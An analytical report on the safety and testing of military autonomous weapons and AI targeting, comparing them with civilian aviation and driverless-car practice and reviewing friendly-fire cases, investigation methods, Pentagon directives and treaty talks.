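| Harmful interaction | Autonomous forces escalated in RAND's war game (2020) | Trading programs drove down share prices (2010) | Halt all traders at once | Enemies have no shared exchange |

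Combat interferes with some of these remedies far more than others. War did not prevent US staff from correcting the Minab record in the ten years before the strike. Combat interferes most when weapons must act within seconds or when the enemy keeps changing tactics.

### Why testing proves less

The rule of three applies to weapons as well as to driverless cars. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that an air defence system fires on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the friendly aircraft it meets. The number of trials it must complete without a single wrongful engagement is about:

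3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000

If the system makes one mistake along the way, the number rises to about 47,000.

At 20 trials a day on 250 days a year, a test range would need six years to run about 30,000 trials. Software changes much faster than that. If the army updated it every three months, each version would get 1,250 trials, and a perfect record would show only that its error rate was below about 1 in 400.

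A war provides more trials, but perhaps still not enough. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign, and Patriot missiles shot down two of them. If each sortie counts as one trial, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 in 20,500, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 in 6,500. The whole campaign was therefore not enough to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

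Engineers can cheaply simulate 30,000 encounters, but a simulation contains only the situations they thought of. Live tests can also be too easy. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that government auditors found this problem in the Aegis trials held before the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left that area shortly before a test. Crews could therefore work out roughly when an attack would come, where it would come from and what kind it would be.

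The rule of three also holds only if the trials resemble later use, which an adapting enemy can prevent. Suppose a recognition program fails only when a vehicle carries one particular pattern of netting, which happens once in 10,000 random trials. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every vehicle, and the program will then fail almost every time.

Developers can look for such weaknesses before the enemy does. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed a learning program's surroundings deliberately instead of at random, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. But developers cannot be sure from such a search that they have found every weakness.

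Civilian systems also have adversaries, but they may face prison for tricking other people's software, whereas deceiving the enemy's software is part of a soldier's job. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation that a regulator said had helped create the conditions for the 2010 crash.

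Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about civilian methods in *Software-Defined Defence*. They argue that engineers have often proved these methods in cars, factories and power grids under requirements as demanding as those of defence, so armed forces can adapt them instead of starting afresh. They acknowledge that civilian developers never designed for jamming and deliberate attack, and they list adversarial testing among the first tasks for 2026 and 2027. Their research institute, fortiss, hopes to do some of this work. Their argument supports reusing the methods, but a safety record from civilian roads would not carry over to war.

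### Stopping and checking under attack

Grounding an airliner after a failure harms nobody, but taking an air defence unit out of service may leave people exposed to attack. On 1 March 2026, the day before Kuwaiti forces shot down three American jets by mistake, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Had Kuwait grounded its fighters after the mistake, as regulators grounded the 737 MAX, it would have had fewer aircraft to meet the next drones.

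For some weapons, stopping is also technically difficult. Scharre assesses an autonomous weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person can correct it. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone both home in on radars. A crew launches a HARM at a known or likely radar, and it searches a small area for a short time, while a Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a friendly radar. A stop command would reduce the danger, but only while the radio link worked.

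Human review uses up the time available for firing. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to shoot down an object after detecting it, and a careful check takes 20 seconds. One operator can then check three objects. But the enemy decides how many to send, and if 12 arrive together, the operator must let the software decide about nine of them, hold fire on those nine, or spend only five seconds on each of the 12.

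Human review is sometimes fast enough for combat. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms every target before the gun fires. The operator's job is narrow because the software already provides most of the protection for friendly aircraft. But some attacks come too fast for an operator to confirm each target, so at least 30 countries have defences with a mode that fires without waiting for approval.

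### Where to set the firing threshold

If software gives each object a score, someone has to choose the score above which the battery fires. A stricter threshold spares more friendly aircraft but misses more missiles. The figures in this table are invented. They assume that 5,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery, that two people die in each aircraft it shoots down, and that each missed missile kills ten people.

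| Threshold | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles missed | Deaths if 10 missiles come | Deaths if 500 missiles come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 1% | 101 | 150 |
| Middle | 0.2% | 5% | 25 | 270 |
| Strict | 0.02% | 10% | 12 | 502 |

The strict threshold results in the fewest deaths when the enemy fires ten missiles, but in more than three times as many deaths as the lenient one when the enemy fires 500. The commander has to choose a threshold before knowing how many missiles the enemy will fire, and an enemy who learns that the threshold is strict has a reason to fire more.

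The best choice also depends on who is in the aircraft. At the middle threshold, the battery shoots down ten friendly aircraft. If one of them were an airliner with 290 people on board, the deaths in the ten-missile case would rise from 25 to 313.

Better identification can reduce both kinds of error. A reliable identification friend or foe (IFF) system would let a missile-defense battery spare more friendly aircraft at every firing threshold without missing more missiles. Until engineers achieve that, changing the threshold can reduce deaths from one kind of error only by increasing deaths from the other.

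Cars involve a similar trade-off, but a false alarm usually does less harm. A car that brakes for a plastic bag will annoy its passengers and may occasionally cause a rear-end collision. Its developer can therefore set a low threshold for braking.

### Secrecy and early fielding

Airbus alerted airlines to the A320's suspect computer 29 days after the JetBlue incident. The Defense Science Board finished its study of the Patriot in June 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns. In January 2005 it published a summary with three pages of text, and the government classified the full report.

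Armed forces have a good reason for some of this secrecy. When Airbus publishes a fault, every airline can act on it, but if a navy announces that its ships are losing IFF replies, an enemy can plan an attack around the fault.

Military investigators leave out the companies that design the systems. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found that it never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding attributes such omissions to the inquiries' staff, who are usually military operators and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The NTSB is an independent agency, so it had less reason to avoid Boeing's design decisions after the Lion Air crash.

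Rivalry between states also rewards early fielding. According to Ding, auditors found that the Army had "believed it necessary to proceed" with production of the Patriot even though tests had revealed major problems. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Sofia and colleagues report that European procurement long took 10 to 20 years, while a new €115 million EU fund is meant to get technology to the armed forces within one to three.

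Delay can also lead to deaths in war. A better drone is of no use to Ukrainian soldiers if it arrives after they have lost their position, and a country that suspends a weapon in wartime may put itself in more danger. Companies also compete to be first, but nobody in San Francisco was in more danger because California had suspended Cruise's permits.

### Three explanations of accidents

Some military accidents may have been avoidable despite these obstacles. There are three schools of thought on how far organisations can prevent accidents in complex systems.

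Charles Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems because the requirements for controlling them are contradictory. Errors spread quickly, so someone at the centre must have control. But only people on the spot understand the problem well enough to improvise, so they need control too.

Members of the high-reliability school reply that some organisations manage both. These organisations train constantly, study small failures and defer to whoever knows most about a problem. Their staff have the same goals, so managers can trust them to act on their own. Researchers in this school drew partly on the safety records of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines.

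Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

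The Vincennes provides some of Ding's best evidence. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy discussed the written requirements with the engineers in only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for much the same display.

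Another explanation of the false descent fits Perrow's theory better. The Aegis computer may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. Ding answers that the designers should have made the system alert operators when it changed a track number. That criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight.

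Scharre and Ding disagree in a similar way about the Patriot shootdowns of a Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003. Scharre treats both as normal accidents, in which several failures happened to combine. Ding accepts this for the F/A-18, because designers would have found it hard to foresee that pulses from radars close together could create false missile tracks when the radars followed the same aircraft. But testers had already seen the software mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles before it made that mistake with the Tornado. Scharre also concedes that the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust were preventable, so Ding's explanation of the Tornado shootdown is stronger.

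Ding overstates the case in arguing that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the clock error at Dhahran. Officials had two weeks to use the Israeli data, but they never told crews how many hours the system could safely run. The high-reliability school recommends learning from a small failure before it becomes a large one.

The same school of thought best explains the Gettysburg shootdown. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which units that work apart slowly depart from written procedures. This does little harm until the units suddenly have to act closely together. The Gettysburg had spent most of the preceding weeks away from its group when it had to tell returning jets from missiles.

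But the school may be too optimistic about combat. Ding points out that many of the military operations its researchers studied, such as non-combat flying, protected safety from competing priorities. Units at war may lack that protection. The Gettysburg's group, for example, had cut short a joint exercise for lack of refuelling ships.

Ding's remedy is to develop software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, Air Force programmers working this way repaired overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours. But this was only one mission, and a planning error would probably have diverted an aircraft, not destroyed one. Short cycles help engineers correct known faults sooner, but each update can introduce a new fault. Waymo also updates its software often, and one update caused some of its cars to drive past school buses.

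The next table matches the main cases to these explanations. "Complexity" means Perrow's theory, "organisation" the high-reliability school, and "development" Ding's account.

| Failure | Best explanation | Could people have prevented it with what they already knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error, 1991 | Development and organisation | Yes, by restarting the system |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Development | Yes |
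| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Complexity | Only partly |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Development | Probably the false altitude, but not the difficulty of identifying distant aircraft |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Organisation | Yes |
| Minab school, 2026 | Organisation and development | Yes |
| NORAD false alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Complexity | Largely |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | Complexity | Only partly |
| Drone boat and towboat, 2025 | Complexity and development | Largely |
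| Air France 447, 2009 | Complexity and organisation | Only partly |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Development | Yes |
| Uber, 2018 | Development and organisation | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | Complexity | Only partly |
| Disguises and jamming in Ukraine | None of the three | No |

Hindsight makes accidents look more preventable than they were. Scharre notes that people could have prevented almost any famous disaster if they had foreseen that particular failure, but nobody can foresee every failure. Any large system also has many known faults, and investigators later pick out the one that mattered. Still, several warnings were quite specific. A Boeing test pilot had described the result of an MCAS failure as catastrophic, and an American analyst had recorded the changes at the Minab school seven years before the strike.

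None of the three explanations fits the last row, because all three describe organisations failing through their own decisions. In Ukraine, each side is trying to make the other's software fail, and better procurement on one side would not stop the other from trying.

### People also shoot down their own aircraft

People misidentify aircraft even without misleading software, so automated weapons shouldn't be rejected just because they make mistakes. If people would make more mistakes in the same situation, not using the software could lead to more deaths.

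A recent example is the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, which all six crew members survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (Ryan) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) reports that an unconfirmed video suggests the fighter was within visual range. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not.

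A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query an unknown aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe) and, if they get no friendly reply, fly close enough to look at it. But pilots can also misidentify aircraft by sight, as in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

The cause of the Kuwaiti shootdown is still uncertain. New Lines Magazine leaves open the possibility that a Patriot battery fired. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports an interview on Iranian state television in which pilots said their attack on an American camp had caused the confusion. They had an obvious motive to say so, but their claim illustrates how an enemy can provoke human errors as well as software errors.

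If the reports about the fighter are right, one pilot destroyed more friendly aircraft in a morning than all the Patriot batteries did in the 2003 campaign. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft Kuwaiti pilots met and did not fire on, so this comparison does not show that pilots are more dangerous than Patriots.

Governments record nearly every road death and estimate how many miles people drive. Conditions are similar enough from year to year that last year's death rate is a useful guide to this year's. When a taxi has no driver, analysts can also compare its crashes directly with those of human drivers.

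Error rates are hard to estimate in war because forces rarely record when someone correctly held fire. They may also keep mistakes secret or blame them on the enemy, and the error rate can change within hours as an attack begins. Even with a perfect count of encounters, an estimate based on few known mistakes would be imprecise. With only one known mistake, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate, a roughly 220-fold range.

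People and software also share most of these decisions, which makes it hard to calculate a separate error rate for either. A person approved the shot at the Tornado after the software had mislabelled the aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew chose to fire, but faulty equipment had left them without the information they needed.

Public accounts often omit the details an analyst would need to tell the two apart. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a military statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The statement did not give the other aircraft's type or explain the error. The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*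 (Toropin, 2026).

A lower average error rate would not by itself show that an automated system is safer than human crews. Scharre argues that people make different mistakes in the same situation, while identical machines can all make the same one. For example, suppose the crews of 100 batteries each make a mistake on one day in 100, independently of one another. They will average one mistake a day, and will make ten or more on the same day only about once in 36,000 years. If software instead makes all 100 batteries fail together on one day in 200, it will average half as many mistakes, but they will come 100 at a time.

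Human errors are less independent than this example assumes. The Kuwaiti pilot, if the reports are right, repeated the same mistake three times, and the Gettysburg's crew all relied on the same faulty equipment.

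## Which safety practices carry over to military systems

Ten practices from aviation, nuclear command and road traffic could reduce failures like those in the six military cases. Armed forces can use, with few changes, the practices that gather information, such as investigations and incident reports. They have to modify the practices that withdraw a weapon or delay a shot, and some of these fail when an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

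| Practice | Failure it would reduce | Existing military use | Main cost | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Design faults that recur | British accident investigators | Risk of revealing weaknesses | Largely intact |
| Protected incident reporting | Known faults that never reach engineers | US Air Force aircrew | Staff time | Largely intact |
| Continuous exposure data | Unknown error rates | Partial, such as the Vincennes's tapes | Storage and secrecy | Largely intact |
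| Fleet-wide recall | Common-mode failures | Peacetime groundings | Gaps in defences | With changes |
| Certification before use | Untested or misjudged hazards | Senior reviews of US autonomous weapons | Delay | With changes |
| Operating limits | Distribution shift | US design rules on time and area | The enemy can exploit them | With changes |
| Staged release | Faults in new software | Front-line trials in Ukraine | Several versions to support | With changes |
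| Independent confirmation | False alarms and stale data | Nuclear warning | More missed attacks | With changes |
| Two-person approval | One person's error | Nuclear launch | More staff | For planned strikes, but not against salvos |
| Added decision time | Automation bias | Little in fast air defence | Lost interceptions | Fails when seconds matter |

### Safety investigations and command investigations

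US forces can hold two investigations after the same accident. One is a safety investigation, meant to prevent another accident. Its investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders cannot use statements made under that promise to punish anyone. The services can release the facts but withhold the confidential statements and the investigators' analysis of causes.

A command investigation, one form of legal investigation, gathers evidence that commanders can use for discipline, compensation claims and public explanations. Its witnesses have more reason to be guarded than those in a safety investigation because they are not promised confidentiality. This is also the report that the service can publish, after removing classified and private details, as the Navy did after the Gettysburg shootdown. Pentagon rules require a legal investigation after friendly fire but leave a safety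 investigation optional.

Neither kind of military investigation is as independent as an NTSB investigation, because the armed forces normally appoint the investigators. Britain has moved closer to the civilian model. After a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an outside review led the Ministry of Defence to create a separate Military Aviation Authority. The ministry also has an accident investigation branch outside the chain of command of the units it investigates, and it publishes many inquiry reports with sensitive passages removed.

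An American equivalent would need investigators with security clearances, access to manufacturers' records and freedom to criticise procurement officials. It would help most with failures that begin in design, which military inquiries have tended to leave out. It would interfere little with combat, because investigators start work after a failure has happened.

### Recording near misses and correct decisions

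The US Air Force's Aviation Safety Action Program lets aircrew report their own mistakes confidentially. The same protection could cover a Patriot operator who notices that the software has labelled a helicopter as a missile and holds fire. Because nobody is hurt, the software's error may go unrecorded unless reporting is easy and safe.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository would be more useful if it also included the number of correct decisions, because engineers can't calculate an error rate from errors alone.

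Air defence units could collect some of this exposure data in peacetime by running their software near busy airports with the launchers disconnected. A battery that tracked 300 flights a day would reach 30,000 in 100 days, about as many as the trials in the previous section would need to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. The result would apply only to ordinary flights and would reveal little about how the software would handle a damaged jet returning through jamming with a broken IFF, but the test could expose common errors cheaply before a war.

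### Changing software without leaving a gap

Armed forces already ground aircraft in peacetime. In December 2023 the US military grounded its V-22 Ospreys for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people. During an attack, a force could withdraw faulty software from one battery at a time. If each of 12 batteries needs three hours to reload an earlier version, all of them can change within 36 hours while 11 remain on duty. This works only if the army has kept an earlier version that it trusts, and if the fault is less dangerous than a gap in the defences.

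Military recalls also need a different chain of authority. Waymo can send new software directly to cars it owns. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their software in a dispute. But urgent corrections also have to wait for an official's approval, so the armed forces need someone on call who can give it.

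The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command might be a suitable body to hold that authority. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach its first operational stage by October 2027. The mission statement it quotes focuses on building drones quickly and cheaply.

Staged release can limit common-mode failures as well as reveal new faults. If half the batteries keep the old version for a month, a fault in the new one can disable at most half of them. In war, a force could send new recognition software first to units that fight far from civilians. This would also let the enemy observe the software early, and the enemy might save a countermeasure until every unit was using it.

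Operating limits are harder to keep in war because commanders have strong reasons to exceed them, as they did with the Patriot in 1991. A policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a more recent example. Maven's vision software had learned mainly from images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly when US staff used it to follow refugees in Ukraine, until they added images from there. Military systems should therefore warn users who exceed the limits and record who chose to continue, rather than lock them out. A lock could leave a unit defenceless, and an enemy who learned of it could attack from just outside the permitted area.

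### Confirmation, a second person and more time

Independent confirmation is most practical for targets that commanders choose in advance. For a fixed building, an analyst who has not seen the database's label could check a recent image. Against missiles, a second type of sensor could provide confirmation. But if each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of real missiles, a battery that fires only when both detect one will miss almost 10 per cent. An enemy could also stop the battery from firing by jamming either sensor.

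Two-person approval suits the same planned strikes, provided the second person examines separate evidence. For the hypothetical list of 10,000 sites in the Minab example, a second check would raise the analysts needed from about four to eight. A crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time for a second approver.

Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must respond without delay would be exempt. The five-second figure is based partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. ARI concludes that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that this picture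 keeps improving until about seven seconds.

The exemption would probably have covered the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Five seconds would also have done little to protect the school at Minab. If Congress extended the rule to targets proposed by software, one officer could still approve 1,000 of them in 83 minutes, at five seconds each. The proposal would be more useful for making commanders justify removing the person from the decision. It might matter most for attack drones with a working radio link, because a few seconds could let the pilot notice an ambulance.

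### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them, but no major new limits on developing these weapons.

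Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest their safety features after software changes. The design must keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must stop or request input from an operator. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact, it may attack only targets that a person has already selected. Ukraine's terminal guidance would meet this rule.

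Under the directive, operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need senior review, so a new Patriot or Aegis could avoid it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations. The directive also does not cover decision support systems such as Maven.

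NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and also requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update.

Outside experts disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would cover future systems that act without human approval, but not Maven as US forces now use it, because people approve each strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would cover Maven's current use too. They want the directive to require one named, accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and careful human review of every target the software generates. Their proposal fits the failure at Minab better, but it would need many more reviewers or fewer targets.

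### Faster adoption with fewer testers

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed", as ARI reports, and aims to deploy leading commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In a month, testers can put thousands of questions to a language model but can hold far fewer exercises in which tired officers use its answers under pressure, and those exercises are where automation bias would show.

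In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the number of tests may not fall as sharply. But DOT&E warned about poor Patriot training in 2010 and 2014, and a smaller staff will have more trouble catching such problems.

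The Senate committee's draft would also require the same office to make sure that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to keep failures to a minimum. Designers would have to let operators supervise and stop a system, and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would permit AI in nuclear targeting. These rules are not yet law. The versions of the wider bill that the House and Senate released on 8 December still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

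NSPM-11 sets more ambitious goals for testing than the budget does. It ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, and a plan that should include an AI test range if Congress funds it. It also defines "AI incident response", but no order in its public text uses the term.

### Certification before a contract

ARI wants companies to prove that an AI system is robust, explainable and open to human oversight before they win a contract. Each system would come with a "model card", a standard document that lists its training data, its known failures, and the conditions in which soldiers should not use it. A good card for Maven's vision software would have warned staff about the problems in Ukraine. At Minab, a card could have helped only if it was detailed enough to warn staff that the software did not check for old records.

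The argument for acting early is that design choices are hard to reverse once a weapon is in service. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise miss "hidden AI". It also recommends that the Pentagon give companies and testers shared, validated simulations, so that small firms don't have to pay to build their own.

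A company that has not yet built a weapon cannot prove that the weapon is safe. Requiring certification before awarding a contract therefore suits finished products better than new designs. For a new design, the Pentagon could pay for a prototype and require certification before ordering large numbers.

Certificates also go out of date. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which forces buy hardware over decades while its software has to change within days or hours. They propose incremental certification, to be demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. This could let engineers recheck only the parts that an update affects. But an update may also change parts they did not recheck, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

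### British, Chinese and Russian practice

JSP 936, Britain's main rule book for military AI, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers defence AI in general, including programs that only give advice. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it has no law against them.

China has called for human control over weapons while proposing a very narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working stop button would not meet this definition. China publishes little about how its forces test their systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether its practice is stricter.

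Russia has opposed a binding treaty. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia keeps improving the V2U, a drone the paper describes as fully autonomous. The paper says in one place that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### The Geneva talks and the 1972 naval agreement

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

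UN talks in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons on 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997, but the countries that opposed it would probably stay out.

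A treaty limiting AI would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring their neutron radiation. No comparable instrument can show what a program will do. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss measures that build confidence through openness and cooperation.

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a useful precedent because it regulated behaviour that each side could see. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. The two navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, and some confrontations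 still occurred, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Uncrewed ships might broadcast whether a person was controlling them, keep a fixed distance from foreign vessels, and signal when they had lost contact with their operators. Governments could also promise to call each other before retaliating for the loss of an uncrewed vehicle. Radar would show if a ship came too close, so neither side would have to inspect the other's code.

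Such rules might have clarified the purpose of the lone Chinese destroyer in RAND's war game. They would reduce accidental escalation before a war but do little once fighting had begun. The negotiators in 1972 could rely on captains to use judgement when a rule did not fit, but uncrewed ships would need more exact rules. If a rule made uncrewed ships keep a fixed distance from other vessels, an opponent could use its own ships to herd them away.

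### Lives lost through delay

Military officials reply that slow approval also harms people. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that uncrewed weapons keep people out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

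ARI accepts that autonomy is valuable, especially when jamming cuts off human control, but points out that nobody can then correct a mistake. ARI and CSIS disagree less about testing than they seem to, because CSIS also wants evaluation before each increase in autonomy. It wants experience to come from American exercises, where a mistake is less likely to kill civilians.

How long to delay a new system for testing depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two lives a month at a base under regular attack. It also has a one in ten chance of containing a fault that would bring down a transport aircraft with 60 people on board, and six more months of testing would find the fault. Waiting would lose 12 lives and save six on average, so the commander should accept the gun now and keep it pointed away from the runway approach. At a quiet base where the gun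 would save one life a year, the same wait would lose half a life on average and still save six, so that base should wait for the tests.
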